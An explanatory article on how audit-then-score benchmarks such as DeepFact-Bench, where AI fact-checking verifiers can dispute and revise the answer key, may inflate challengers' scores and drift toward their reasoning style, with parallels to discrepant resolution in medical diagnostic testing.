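# How revising a benchmark can tune it to the verifiers it tests

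## How a benchmark with revisable answers works

A benchmark is a standard set of test items that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Its makers write an answer key containing the answer they consider correct for each item, and a system's score is usually the share of items on which it matches the key. In most benchmarks the makers don't revise the key, so any mismatch counts as the system's mistake.

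Some recent benchmarks let the system under test dispute an answer. A human expert or another AI system rules on the dispute, and a successful challenge changes the answer key before the score is computed. This removes real errors, but the challenges all come from the kind of system the benchmark is meant to measure. Over many rounds, the key can shift toward answers that such systems tend to find and argue for. A high score then partly reflects how closely a system resembles those tested earlier.

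A detailed example is DeepFact-Bench, which Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), a group from Duke University, Amazon and Boston University, present in *DeepFact*. DeepFact-Bench scores verifiers, which are systems that judge whether evidence supports a claim. Its claims are sentences from deep research reports, the long syntheses of many sources that AI agents now write on request. A verifier reads a sentence together with the report around it, checks it against the wider literature, and returns one of three verdicts:

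- Supported: sources back every factual element of the sentence, and no equally credible source contradicts any of it.
- Contradictory: a reliable source refutes some part of the sentence, and no equally strong evidence stands on the other side.
- Inconclusive: some part lacks support, but no credible source refutes it.

When they compute scores, Huang and colleagues merge the Contradictory and Inconclusive labels into one category, "unsupported". A sentence counts as unsupported if any part of it is.

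### Why a fixed key fails when claims take hours to check

With a fixed key, the score of a verifier $M$ on $N$ claims is

$$\text{Score}(M) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i^{h}\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the verifier's verdict on claim $i$, $y_i^{h}$ is the verdict a human expert recorded, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't include the true answer, so when the expert is wrong, a verifier scores 1 for repeating the mistake and 0 for getting the claim right.

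This matters because experts can easily make mistakes when checking deep research reports. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a single hard claim could take hours to check, one report could contain hundreds of claims, and annotators' attention declined over a long session. Even small gaps in expertise caused problems. Specialists in reinforcement learning for language models were often slower and less accurate on a report about retrieval-augmented generation (language models that look up documents before they answer), although outsiders would consider both topics part of the same field. Adding a second annotator, the usual remedy, helped little. People working slightly outside their specialty tended to defer to the first annotator, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more correct.

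The team then ran a controlled study to measure how accurate expert verdicts are. They recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each with a first-author, peer-reviewed publication in the area they would check. Each student wrote six research questions in their specialty. Three deep research systems (one from OpenAI, one from Google and one open-source) wrote reports on those questions, and each student kept the three reports they felt most confident they could verify, one per system.

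The researchers drew 40 claims from each report. They favoured claims central to the report's argument and claims that an automatic checker had marked as doubtful. The checker was SmolAgents, an open-source search agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The same agent and model later became the benchmark's first challenger, so the challenger's output had influenced which claims entered the benchmark before any audit began.

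About a quarter of the items were hidden test claims, whose answers the researchers already knew. (The DeepFact paper calls them micro-golds.) The students knew that hidden tests existed and that full pay depended on passing them, but they did not know which claims they were. Most of these claims contained a planted error. The researchers took a real sentence from a report and altered it, following a taxonomy of mistakes that they had seen AI systems make in the pilot. The taxonomy follows the stages of research:

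- Collection errors concern where evidence comes from. In a sentence about antibiotic resistance genes in soil, the researchers swapped two citations, so that each paper received credit for the other's finding.
- Analysis errors misstate what the evidence contains. "About one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells became one in every 300.
- Generalization errors stretch a finding too far. A study of 245 Duolingo learners had found grit to be among the factors behind better listening scores. The altered sentence called it the primary factor, with little influence from motivation or age.

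This method takes little work, because the researchers only have to confirm that their change made the sentence false. For the true hidden claims, they chose sentences with an explicit citation and a narrow scope, such as one statistic. A language model checked that the cited source supported each sentence, and then a person checked both the support and the scope. The finished test set contains 143 hidden claims, 120 of them with planted errors.

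Working alone, the students gave the right verdict on 60.8% of the hidden claims, although they reported high confidence in their answers. Since 120 of the 143 claims were false, someone who marked every hidden claim unsupported without reading it would have scored 84%. The students got 56 wrong, and only 23 of the hidden claims were true, so they must have missed at least 33 planted errors. Their score therefore mostly reflects how often a motivated specialist overlooks a subtle falsehood in a fluent report. It is a much weaker guide to how they would do on ordinary claims, because only 27% of the test sentences without a planted error turned out to be unsupported. The sample is also small, since fifteen reports at three per student works out to five students. Faulty test items do not explain the low score, because when the researchers later showed the students how they had built the hidden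 claims, the students agreed with all but one of the intended answers (99.3%).

Fixed keys also contain errors in tasks that look more mechanical. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used language models to help recompute the answers in MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, then asked physicians to work out 50 of them independently. The recomputed answers were substantially closer to the physicians' than the published key was. Four current models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the published key, and the same outputs scored substantially higher against the recomputed one. Most of that comparison uses the recomputed answers as a stand-in for physicians' judgement, so it is stronger evidence for the direction of the error than for its exact size.

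### Audit-then-score, step by step

Huang and colleagues' alternative is a protocol called audit-then-score. As its name suggests, disputes come first and the score comes after. The benchmark at round $t$ is a set of records, one per claim:

$$B_t = \{(c_i,\, d_i,\, y_i^{(t)},\, \rho_i^{(t)})\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

Here $c_i$ is the claim, $d_i$ is the report it comes from, $y_i^{(t)}$ is the current verdict, and $\rho_i^{(t)}$ is the rationale, the written reasons and evidence behind that verdict. The answer key at round $t$ is the list of current verdicts. Human experts write the starting version, $B_0$. Each round has four steps.

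1. A verifier $M_t$, now in the role of challenger, goes through all the claims and produces its own verdict $\hat{y}_i$ and rationale $\hat{\rho}_i$ for each.
2. Wherever $\hat{y}_i$ differs from $y_i^{(t)}$, the challenger's verdict and rationale go into a list of proposals.
3. An auditor $A_t$, either a human expert or an AI agent, compares the two rationales for each disputed claim and accepts the proposal if the challenger's has better evidence or is more coherent. The accepted proposals form the set $\Delta B_t$.
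4. The maintainers write the accepted proposals into the benchmark, which gives $B_{t+1} = B_t \oplus \Delta B_t$, and only then score the challenger, against the new verdicts $y_i^{(t+1)}$.

Suppose a student reads the altered Duolingo sentence in the opening round, finds it plausible, and marks it Supported. The challenger looks up the study, sees that grit was one factor among several, and returns Contradictory with a rationale that cites the passage. Because the two verdicts differ, the claim goes to the auditor, who compares the student's short justification with the challenger's evidence and accepts the change. The sentence becomes Contradictory in $B_1$, and the challenger gets the point. The challenger would have lost the point if the answer key were fixed, or if the auditor had rejected the proposal and kept the old verdict.

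The protocol is based on the idea that judging a dispute is easier than labelling from scratch. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, the team's account for general readers, says that an expert labelling from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement alone, while an auditor can concentrate on two concrete cases.

To be accepted, a proposal has to persuade the auditor more than the rationale already on file, which may be weak, and a strong case for a wrong verdict can win. The challenger's rationale then enters the benchmark along with its verdict, so the next challenger may be arguing against text that an earlier challenger wrote. The auditor sees only disagreements between the verifier and the key. If both give the same wrong verdict on a claim, which is a shared error, no proposal is made and the mistake stays.

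Because the answer key can change, a score means little without a version number. The maintainers are to publish a changelog of accepted revisions and keep snapshots, which are frozen, numbered versions of the benchmark. Comparing scores over time requires either using a single snapshot or re-scoring old outputs against a stated version. In the version of the DeepFact paper that appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, Huang and colleagues report their verifier scores on a frozen release.

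### Three rounds of challenges

To test the protocol, the team kept the students as auditors and introduced three challengers, from weakest to strongest. The first was SmolAgents on GPT-4.1, in which a main agent can call on a second agent to search the web. The second was the team's own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, also on GPT-4.1. It reads the whole report, plans search queries, summarises the documents it finds, and then searches each document again with follow-up questions to recover details the summaries left out. If the evidence still seems insufficient, it runs more searches within a set budget. The third was DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5. The students did not know how good any of the challengers were, and were told that both the agents' verdicts and their own could contain errors.

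After each round the researchers checked the key against the hidden test claims. The counts in the table follow from the percentages.

| Round | Challenger | Accuracy of the key on hidden test claims | Correct, of 143 | Test claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (experts alone) | 60.8% | 87 | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 115 | 361 | 21.1% |
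| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 122 | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 90.9% | 130 | 182 | 5.7% |

(Elsewhere in the paper Huang and colleagues put the second-round figure at 86%, a difference of one claim.)

Most of the gain came in the first round. According to the paper's breakdown of that round, the student and the agent were both initially right on 64 of the 143 hidden claims. On another 63, one was right and the other wrong. The students settled 51 of these disagreements correctly, giving up a wrong verdict 32 times and keeping a right one 19 times. They settled the other 12 incorrectly, keeping a wrong verdict eight times and giving up a right one four times. Had the researchers copied SmolAgents' verdicts into the key, it would have been right on 104 hidden claims, or about 73%. The human audit raised that to 115, so the students were adding judgement of their own.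 Both the student and the agent were wrong on the remaining 16 claims, and the round corrected none of them.

Later gains were smaller but probably real. In the paper's statistical test, accuracy rose 4.9 percentage points from round 2 to round 3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.9. The researchers computed the interval by resampling whole reports, since claims from the same report tend to be right or wrong together. They also replayed the rounds with only a random fraction of the disputes audited. Accuracy after three rounds was 76.2% when a quarter were audited and 89.5% when three quarters were, nearly as high as when all were audited. A stricter rule, which required both the human auditor and an AI auditor to agree to a revision, raised second-round accuracy from 86% to 88% but lowered third-round accuracy from 90.9% to 90.2%, presumably because it blocked some good changes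 as well as some bad ones.

These numbers cannot separate the effect of the challenger's evidence from the effect of a second look. The same students returned to the same claims each round, and the study had no comparison group that re-read its verdicts without an agent. The challengers were also similar. Two of the three were the same program running on different models, so only two designs have ever challenged the answer key. All three ran on OpenAI models, and DeepFact-Eval, which was the challenger in two rounds, has the highest score on the finished benchmark. None of this shows that the accepted corrections are wrong.

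The released benchmark has 944 claims from 20 reports. The 621 claims from the students' fifteen reports make up the test split. The team annotated the other 323 in-house, from five computer science reports, as a validation split for developing verifiers. Building the benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours. On the test split, about two thirds of the expert effort went into the opening round, before any challenger appeared. Later rounds took less effort, which is a good part of the appeal of continuing them.

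### Why a verdict changes

When an auditor accepts a challenge, the benchmark replaces the old verdict with a new one. The old verdict may have been wrong from the beginning, new evidence may have come out since, or the auditor may now be applying a different standard to the same evidence. Huang and colleagues illustrate the first two possibilities with an invented claim, "Method A is better than Method B". One revision corrects an annotator's error, and a later one reverses the verdict again because of newer results. They found real cases of both when they ran DeepFact-Eval on SciFact, an older benchmark of scientific claims that annotators had checked against paper abstracts.

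DeepFact-Eval disagreed with SciFact's answer key on 29 of 188 claims. In 12 of the 29, the researchers found that the abstract on file did not justify the label. For example, the key marks the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as supported. The abstract reports no convincing link for common variants of the CHEK2 gene. But it also describes a rare mutation that was more frequent among patients than among healthy women, with an odds ratio of 2.26, though the confidence interval just includes no effect. These findings are far too weak to rule out any association between the gene and the disease. The label was therefore wrong from the start, and changing it would be a correction.

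Huang and colleagues attribute another disagreement to new evidence. The claim is that in young and middle-aged adults, current or past use of ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events. SciFact's key marks it as supported, based on a 2011 study by Habel and colleagues in which current users had a lower rate of such events than non-users (rate ratio 0.83). DeepFact-Eval marked it unsupported and pointed to newer work with longer follow-up. In their note on the case, Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Medications and Long-Term Risk of Cardiovascular Diseases*, which followed 278,027 people in Sweden for up to 14 years. People who had taken the medication for more than five years had 23% higher odds of cardiovascular disease than people who had taken none.

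Zhang and colleagues' newer study justifies rechecking the claim, but whether it justifies a new verdict depends on whether high blood pressure counts as a serious cardiovascular event. According to the review *Do prescription stimulants increase the risk of adverse cardiovascular events?*, Habel and colleagues' study counted heart attack, sudden cardiac death and stroke as "serious" events. The increase that Zhang and colleagues found was mainly in high blood pressure, with odds 80% higher after five years, and in arterial disease. They found no statistically significant increase in ischemic heart disease, which includes heart attacks, or in cerebrovascular disease, which includes strokes. Other evidence is consistent with the old label. *Risk of Cardiovascular Diseases Associated With Medications Used in Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, a meta-analysis of 19 observational studies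 with more than 3.9 million participants, found no statistically significant association, though it noted that long-term risk needed more study. An auditor who flips the label because of Zhang and colleagues' findings has probably also widened the meaning of "serious".

A standard can also change without new evidence. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) documents this in people grading the outputs of language models. Participants needed criteria to grade, but they worked out those criteria by grading, adding or refining them as they met new kinds of bad output. The paper calls this criteria drift. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), domain experts who had first set criteria from their own knowledge still revised them after seeing what the models produced. The paper leaves open how much of this was a real change of standard and how much was a reaction to those particular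 outputs. The distinction matters for a benchmark because its answer key should not change in reaction to one system's outputs.

DeepFact's definitions leave room for an auditor's standards to shift. A sentence counts as Supported only if the evidence is enough to guarantee it "as stated", which can be read strictly or loosely. In one released example, the sentence says that a research agent's developers tested it on "multi-hop" question sets, meaning questions whose answers require combining several facts, and it names Natural Questions among them. The developers did use Natural Questions, but its questions generally need only a single step. The expert verdict is therefore Contradictory, while DeepFact-Eval had labelled the sentence Supported. A more lenient expert might have done the same. Auditors who read hundreds of rationales could well become stricter or laxer about such details, depending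 on how strict the rationales are. Their verdicts would then change even though the claims and the literature stayed the same.

Drift is a change that moves the answer key toward the habits of its challengers or auditors without bringing it closer to the truth. Correcting an old mistake, catching up with new research, and openly redefining the task are not drift. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) argues for revising a benchmark's definitions when people contest them, provided that each revision produces an explicit, numbered specification and that researchers report results across versions. Readers can then see how the standard has changed.

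In practice, someone has to tell these cases apart. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a workflow that sorts settled disagreements by cause. A labelling error leads to correction of the human rater, an ambiguous specification to new guidelines, and an error by the AI judge to work on the judge. Audit-then-score has no such sorting step. An accepted update consists of a claim number, a verdict and a rationale, so the answer key records a corrected mistake and a changed standard in the same form. Huang and colleagues warn that repeated updates can "subtly tune the benchmark to the reasoning style or retrieval habits" of challengers and auditors, and they plan an expert re-audit once updates exceed 5% of the verdicts.

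## What revising only the disputed answers does to scores

When an auditor accepts a verifier's challenge, the answer key changes and that verifier's score rises. The score rises even if the auditor ruled incorrectly and the change didn't improve the key.

### Why the challenger's score cannot fall

Suppose a verifier disagrees with the answer key on $D$ of $N$ claims, so its score before the audit is $(N-D)/N$. The auditor then accepts $k$ of its challenges. On those $k$ claims the key now contains the verifier's own verdict, and on all the others nothing has changed. The new score is

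$$\text{Score}_{\text{after}} = \frac{N-D+k}{N} = \text{Score}_{\text{before}} + \frac{k}{N}$$

Since $k$ cannot be negative, the score cannot fall. It stays the same if the auditor rejects every challenge and reaches 100% if the auditor accepts them all. This holds only for the challenger's own round. A later challenger may get some of the changed verdicts reversed, and the earlier verifier loses those points if researchers re-score it.

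In DeepFact-Bench, some accepted challenges do not count towards $k$. The score treats Contradictory and Inconclusive as the same, so only a change to or from Supported affects it.

After an audit, a verifier has a point for every claim where it matched the old key or persuaded the auditor. Two verifiers with identical verdicts can therefore get different scores if one writes more convincing rationales.

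Huang and colleagues published figures that show the most that the last challenger, DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5, could have gained from accepted challenges. In round 3, 182 of the 621 test claims needed expert work. If those include every claim the challenger disputed, it already agreed with the key on at least 439 claims, or 70.7%. It scores 87.2% against the finished key, so accepted challenges can explain at most about 16.5 points of its score, assuming that both figures come from the same set of verdicts. The real gain was probably smaller, because some of the disputes may have been between Contradictory and Inconclusive.

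A gain of this kind may be legitimate. If the old key was wrong and the verifier was right, the old score counted a correct judgment as an error. The new score is better than the old one only if it is closer to the verifier's true accuracy.

### How far a score is from the truth

With two possible verdicts, every claim falls into one of four groups. The letters stand for the share of claims in each.

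| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier right** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Verifier wrong** | $c$ | $d$ |

The verifier's true accuracy is $a+b$. Its measured score is the share of claims on which it agrees with the key. That includes $a$, where both are right, and also $d$, because with only two verdicts to choose from, a verifier and a key that are both wrong must have given the same answer. So

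$$\text{measured score} - \text{true accuracy} = (a+d) - (a+b) = d - b$$

The score is too high by the share of shared errors and too low by the share of claims where the verifier is right and the key is wrong. If the two shares happen to be equal, the score is exactly right, however bad the key is. (The formula also works with three verdicts, provided that $d$ counts only the claims on which the verifier and the key give the same wrong one.)

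When an auditor correctly accepts a challenge, the claim moves from $b$ to $a$. The verifier now gets credit for the claim, though its accuracy hasn't changed. When an auditor accepts a wrong challenge, the claim moves from $c$ to $d$, and the verifier gets credit for a mistake. No challenge can move a claim out of $d$, since the verifier and the key agree there.

If the auditor never makes a mistake, every claim in $b$ moves to $a$, no claim enters $d$, and the gap between score and accuracy changes from $d-b$ to $d$. The audit removes the errors that lowered the score but leaves those that raised it. The revised score is therefore closer to the challenger's true accuracy only if $b$ is more than twice $d$. If $b$ is less than twice $d$, the score becomes a worse estimate of accuracy even though the answer key has improved.

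Huang and colleagues also audited older benchmarks in this way. On SciFact, experts reviewed the 29 labels that DeepFact-Eval had disputed, and its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%, so 19 of the 29 no longer counted against it. Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims taken from language models' answers, supplies less evidence to check a label against, so experts relabelled the disputed claims in a blind review. This resolved 22 of 36 disagreements in the verifier's favour and raised the estimate from 82.0% to 93.0%. Huang and colleagues conclude that many of the verifier's apparent errors are flaws in the benchmarks. The reviews support that conclusion, and part of the SciFact review was also blind, with experts comparing two packages of evidence without knowing which came from the benchmark.

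The new accuracy figures are less secure, because the experts reviewed only disagreements. Even if they judged all 29 SciFact disagreements correctly, DeepFact-Eval's accuracy could be at most 94.7%, and only if the other 159 labels, which nobody reviewed, were all correct. If the label and DeepFact-Eval were both wrong on five of those claims, its accuracy would be 92.0%. Blinding makes the experts fairer to both sides, but it can't correct wrong labels on claims they don't review.

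### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers ran into this problem decades earlier. To evaluate a new diagnostic test, they compare its results with those of an often imperfect established test. A better new test is then counted wrong for every infection it finds that the established test misses. One attempted remedy was discrepant resolution. Researchers run both tests on everyone, run a third test (the resolver) on the patients for whom the first two disagree, and replace the established test's result wherever the resolver contradicts it. They then recalculate the new test's performance against the revised results. The new test corresponds to the challenger, the established test to the answer key, and the resolver to the auditor.

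The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews diagnostic tests before they go on sale. Its nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends against using results revised in this way. The appendix works through an invented example with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the disease. Because every patient's true state is known, the example shows what the revision does.

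| New test | Established test | Patients | New test right | New test wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| positive | negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| negative | positive | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| negative | negative | 171 | 165 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **220** | **212** | **8** |

The two tests agree on 211 patients, or 95.9%. The new test is right about 212, or 96.4%, so the original comparison understates its accuracy by one patient. The errors nearly cancel because the new test is right and the established one wrong on eight patients, while both are wrong on seven.

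Next, a perfect resolver settles the nine disagreements, siding with the new test eight times and with the established test once. Agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%, which is seven more patients than the new test got right. Both tests were wrong about those seven, so the resolver never saw them. The revised results are still more accurate than the established test's original results. They are right about 213 patients, up from 205.

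The distortion is much larger among sick patients, because six of the seven shared errors are people with the disease whom both tests missed. The new test actually detects 44 of 51 sick patients, a sensitivity of 86.3%. The revised record contains only 46 sick patients, and the new test detects 45 of them, a sensitivity of 97.8%. Its apparent miss rate therefore falls from about one sick patient in seven to one in 46. The overall figure hides most of this change because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by more than three to one.

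The FDA also points out that settling disagreements by coin flip would raise agreement. With nine disagreements, the coin would side with the new test four or five times on average, lifting agreement to about 98%. Here that would improve the record, because the new test was right in eight of the nine. If it had been wrong in eight, the coin would have raised agreement by the same amount but made the record worse. A rise in the challenger's score is therefore no evidence that the audit was accurate.

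The FDA's guidance calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect standard. A perfect resolver can show which of two tests is right more often, but not by how much. To get an unbiased estimate, researchers would also have to check at least some of the cases where the tests agree. The guidance recommends publishing the original table and describing the result as agreement rather than accuracy.

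The pattern also appears in real studies. *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* evaluated a laboratory's own DNA test for the infection. After a second method settled the discrepant samples, the test's sensitivity rose from 93.6% to 94.5% and its specificity (the share of uninfected patients it correctly clears) from 88.6% to 93.6%. The researchers reran their own test on the discrepant samples and got the same results every time. This shows that the test is consistent, but it could be repeating a mistake, and according to the FDA guidance such reruns give no useful information about performance.

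Discrepant resolution also had defenders, and they had a reasonable case. In *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, Green, Black and Johnson (1998) studied the situation in which researchers most often wanted to use it. New tests that amplify genetic material could find chlamydia infections that cell culture, the established method, missed. Researchers usually retested only the samples that were positive on the new test and negative in culture. Green, Black and Johnson found that this procedure biased the new test's specificity only slightly, and generally less than using culture alone did, so banning it outright would generally have left researchers with a more biased estimate.

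The result for sensitivity was less favourable, and it depended critically on whether culture ever gives a false positive. If 50 of 1,000 patients are infected and culture wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones, that makes nine or ten false positives. The new test will correctly call most of these patients negative, but each will be counted as an infection it missed. The procedure never retests them, because it only retests patients who are positive on the new test and negative on culture.

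Critics, including the statistician Alula Hadgu, objected to the selective retesting. The new test's own results help decide which patients are retested, so the corrections can only favour it. In *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) examined whether discrepant resolution was still better than using the original estimates. They showed algebraically that the resolved estimates are always higher than the originals, as the critics held, but not always further from the truth, because the originals are usually too low, sometimes by a great deal. In one hypothetical case they cite, a test that detects 98% of infections appears to detect only 67.1%, solely because of mistakes in the reference. Either estimate may be closer to the truth, and the disagreements alone don't show which.

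Medical statisticians have mostly agreed with the critics. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on evaluating tests without a perfect reference and reports that discrepant resolution is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased.

The defence is stronger for DeepFact-Bench than for most medical tests, because its starting key had so many errors. The students' first verdicts were wrong on 39% of the hidden test claims, while the established test in the FDA's example gave the wrong result for 7% of patients. With an error rate that high, $b$ could easily be more than twice $d$.

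### The challenger's score in DeepFact's first round

The true answers to the hidden test claims are known whether or not the student and the agent agreed, so these claims reveal shared errors that an audit of disputes would miss. For the first round, in which SmolAgents was the challenger, Huang and colleagues sorted the claims into eight possible combinations, which they call decision flows. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, and the last two columns add whether the agent agreed with the key.

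| Student at first | Agent | Student after audit | Share | Claims | Agreed before | Agrees after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 44.8% | 64 | yes | yes |
| wrong | right | right | 22.4% | 32 | no | yes |
| right | wrong | right | 13.3% | 19 | no | no |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 11.2% | 16 | yes | yes |
| wrong | right | wrong | 5.6% | 8 | no | no |
| right | wrong | wrong | 2.8% | 4 | no | yes |
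| wrong | wrong | right | 0.0% | 0 | yes | no |
| right | right | wrong | 0.0% | 0 | yes | no |

Only the two combinations at the bottom could have lowered the agent's score. Both required the student to change a verdict that the agent agreed with, and the student never did.

Huang and colleagues do not report SmolAgents' score on these claims before and after the audit. The following calculation derives it from their table, on the assumption that all verdicts are two-valued. Before the audit, SmolAgents agreed with the key on 80 of 143 claims, or 55.9%. The students then accepted 36 of its challenges, 32 of them correct and 4 wrong, and agreement rose to 116 claims, or 81.1%. SmolAgents was actually right on 104 claims, or 72.7%. (Adding up the paper's rounded percentages gives 56.0%, 81.2% and 72.8%.)

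The unrevised key therefore understated the agent's accuracy by 16.8 points, and the revised key overstates it by 8.4, so the revision halved the error and reversed its direction. Both gaps match the formula. Before the audit, the agent and the key shared 16 errors, and the agent was right where the key was wrong on 40 claims, a difference of 24 claims against the agent. After the audit, they shared 20 errors, and the agent was right where the key was wrong on only 8 claims, a difference of 12 in the agent's favour.

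A perfect auditor would have made the overstatement larger. The students wrongly rejected eight of the agent's correct challenges, which lowered its score and offset some of the effect of the shared errors. If they had ruled correctly on every dispute, the key would have been right on 127 hidden claims instead of 115, but SmolAgents would have scored 83.9%, 11.2 points too high. Better auditing improves the key but does not reliably make the challenger's own score more accurate.

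The 8.4-point figure is rough. With 143 claims, its 95% interval runs from about 1 point to about 16, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because that interval treats claims from the same report as independent. Most of the hidden claims are also deliberate falsehoods, and the balance between the two kinds of error could be quite different on ordinary sentences. An example in the FDA guidance shows how much the mix of cases matters. If it had four times as many healthy patients and neither test performed any differently, the share of the established test's positives that the new test confirms would fall from 90.9% to 76.8%.

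The audit halved the number of errors in the key, but SmolAgents shared most of those that remained. At first the key was wrong on 56 hidden claims, and SmolAgents made the same mistake on 16 of them, or 29%. That is close to its overall error rate of 27%, so the students' mistakes on these claims had little to do with the agent's. After the audit the key was wrong on 28 claims, and SmolAgents made the same mistake on 20 of them, or 71%.

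### Verifiers that did not challenge

Those remaining errors affect every verifier later scored against the key. When a revision flips a binary verdict, each verifier that agreed with the old verdict loses a point and each one that disagreed gains a point, whether or not it took part in the dispute. The points go to the verifiers that got the claim right if the revision is correct, and to those that make the same mistake as the challenger if it is wrong.

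Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 claims, and an earlier challenger has won 100 revisions to its answer key, 80 of them correct and 20 wrong. For simplicity, assume the key is right on the other 900 claims. Two other verifiers, P and Q, have never challenged anything. Each is right on 840 claims, and each scored 80.0% against the old key. They are right equally often on the 80 claims that were revised correctly. But P makes 18 of the 20 mistakes that the challenger introduced into the key, perhaps because it runs on a model similar to the challenger's, while Q makes only 5.

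| Claims | Number | P right | Q right | P's points, old key | Q's points, old key | P's points, new key | Q's points, new key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not revised | 900 | 778 | 765 | 778 | 765 | 778 | 765 |
| Revised correctly | 80 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Revised wrongly | 20 | 2 | 15 | 2 | 15 | 18 | 5 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **840** | **840** | **800** | **800** | **856** | **830** |

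Against the new key, P scores 85.6% and Q scores 83.0%, a gap of 2.6 points, although the two are equally accurate. The revisions raised the key's accuracy from 92% to 98% and moved both scores closer to the true 84.0%, so someone who checked only the key or only one verifier would see an improvement. But the comparison between P and Q, which was correct under the old key, is now wrong.

The size of the false lead depends only on the wrong revisions. If P shares $s_P$ of them and Q shares $s_Q$, the revisions move P ahead by

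$$\frac{2\,(s_P - s_Q)}{N}$$

The factor of 2 comes in because each wrong revision that P shares and Q doesn't adds one item to P's score and takes one from Q's. Here the lead is $2 \times 13 / 1{,}000$, or 2.6 percentage points. Additional correct revisions would not shrink the lead, as long as P and Q are right on equally many of them.

Assuming that one revision in five is wrong may be pessimistic. In DeepFact's first round, 4 of the 36 accepted challenges on hidden claims were wrong, or about one in nine. At that rate, the false lead would be about 1.4 points if P and Q kept the same shares of the mistakes. But 36 challenges are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could differ for other auditors and challengers.

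Leads of one to three points are large enough to affect some comparisons on DeepFact-Bench. DeepFact-Eval scores 83.4% when it runs on GPT-4.1 and 81.5% when it runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference of 1.9 points. All three challengers that shaped the answer key ran on OpenAI models, which may have helped the GPT-4.1 version. There is no direct evidence that it did, but the gap is small enough that this effect could account for it.

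The benchmark's main result is much more reliable. On GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval leads the best competing system, GPT-Researcher, by 14.3 points. GPT-Researcher and the older fact-checking systems in the comparison never had the chance to dispute the key. Huang and colleagues scored them on the existing snapshot because none did better than DeepFact-Eval on the hidden test claims. The answers to those claims do not depend on any challenger, so DeepFact-Eval probably deserves first place. The size of its lead is less certain, since DeepFact-Eval had its disputes settled before scoring and GPT-Researcher did not.

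Even an auditor who never accepts a wrong challenge can create a false lead. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 claims and its key is wrong on 24 of them. P is right on 12 of the 24, Q is right on the other 12, and they do equally well on the rest. Under the old key, each gets 12 points from the 24 claims, all for mistakes it shares with the key. A challenger that searches the literature the same way as P then disputes the 12 claims P got right, and the auditor correctly accepts every challenge. P now has all 24 points, because it gains 12 for its correct answers and keeps 12 for the mistakes nobody disputed. Q has none, because it loses its 12 points on the corrected claims and its 12 correct answers are still marked wrong. P is now 2.4 percentage points ahead, only because the challenger found the errors that P could also find. This is not drift, because every revision brought the key closer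 to the truth.

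## How auditors come to favour a verifier's way of reasoning

Wrong revisions can enter the answer key because an auditor compares two rationales without knowing the true answer. The rationale with better evidence and reasoning usually supports the correct verdict, but a verifier can write a coherent, well-sourced case for a wrong verdict.

Huang and colleagues published an example in which the claim was that some researchers propose training dedicated reward models (models that predict which outputs people will prefer) to evaluate long texts. DeepFact-Eval labelled the claim Supported, citing a 2025 paper that does credit an earlier group with proposing such a model. The expert labelled it Contradictory because the earlier group had used existing language models as judges and had trained no reward model. The verifier's citation is real and its reasoning is coherent, so an auditor has to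 read the earlier group's work, not just the cited paper, to find the mistake.

### How style enters the answer key

A verifier's style should make little difference when the evidence plainly favours one side, but it matters more on close calls. Suppose one verifier writes long rationales full of citations and tends to accept near matches, while another writes briefly and answers Inconclusive when it finds no source that settles the question. Inconclusive is the right verdict on a claim without good evidence, but the rationale for it may be only "I searched and found nothing". An auditor may find a page of loosely relevant citations for Supported more convincing.

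If the auditor accepts the first verifier's longer rationale over the student's brief justification, later challengers have to be more convincing than that longer rationale. This makes it harder for a terse verifier with the right answer to overturn the verdict. Verifiers with the same habits as the first won't dispute the verdict, because they reach it too. An auditor who reads hundreds of rationales in this style may also come to expect it, and a short answer may then look careless even where it is enough.

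DeepFact's human study departed from this sequence at one step. From the second round on, students who changed a verdict wrote their own rationale for the new one, whereas the published algorithm would have used the challenger's.

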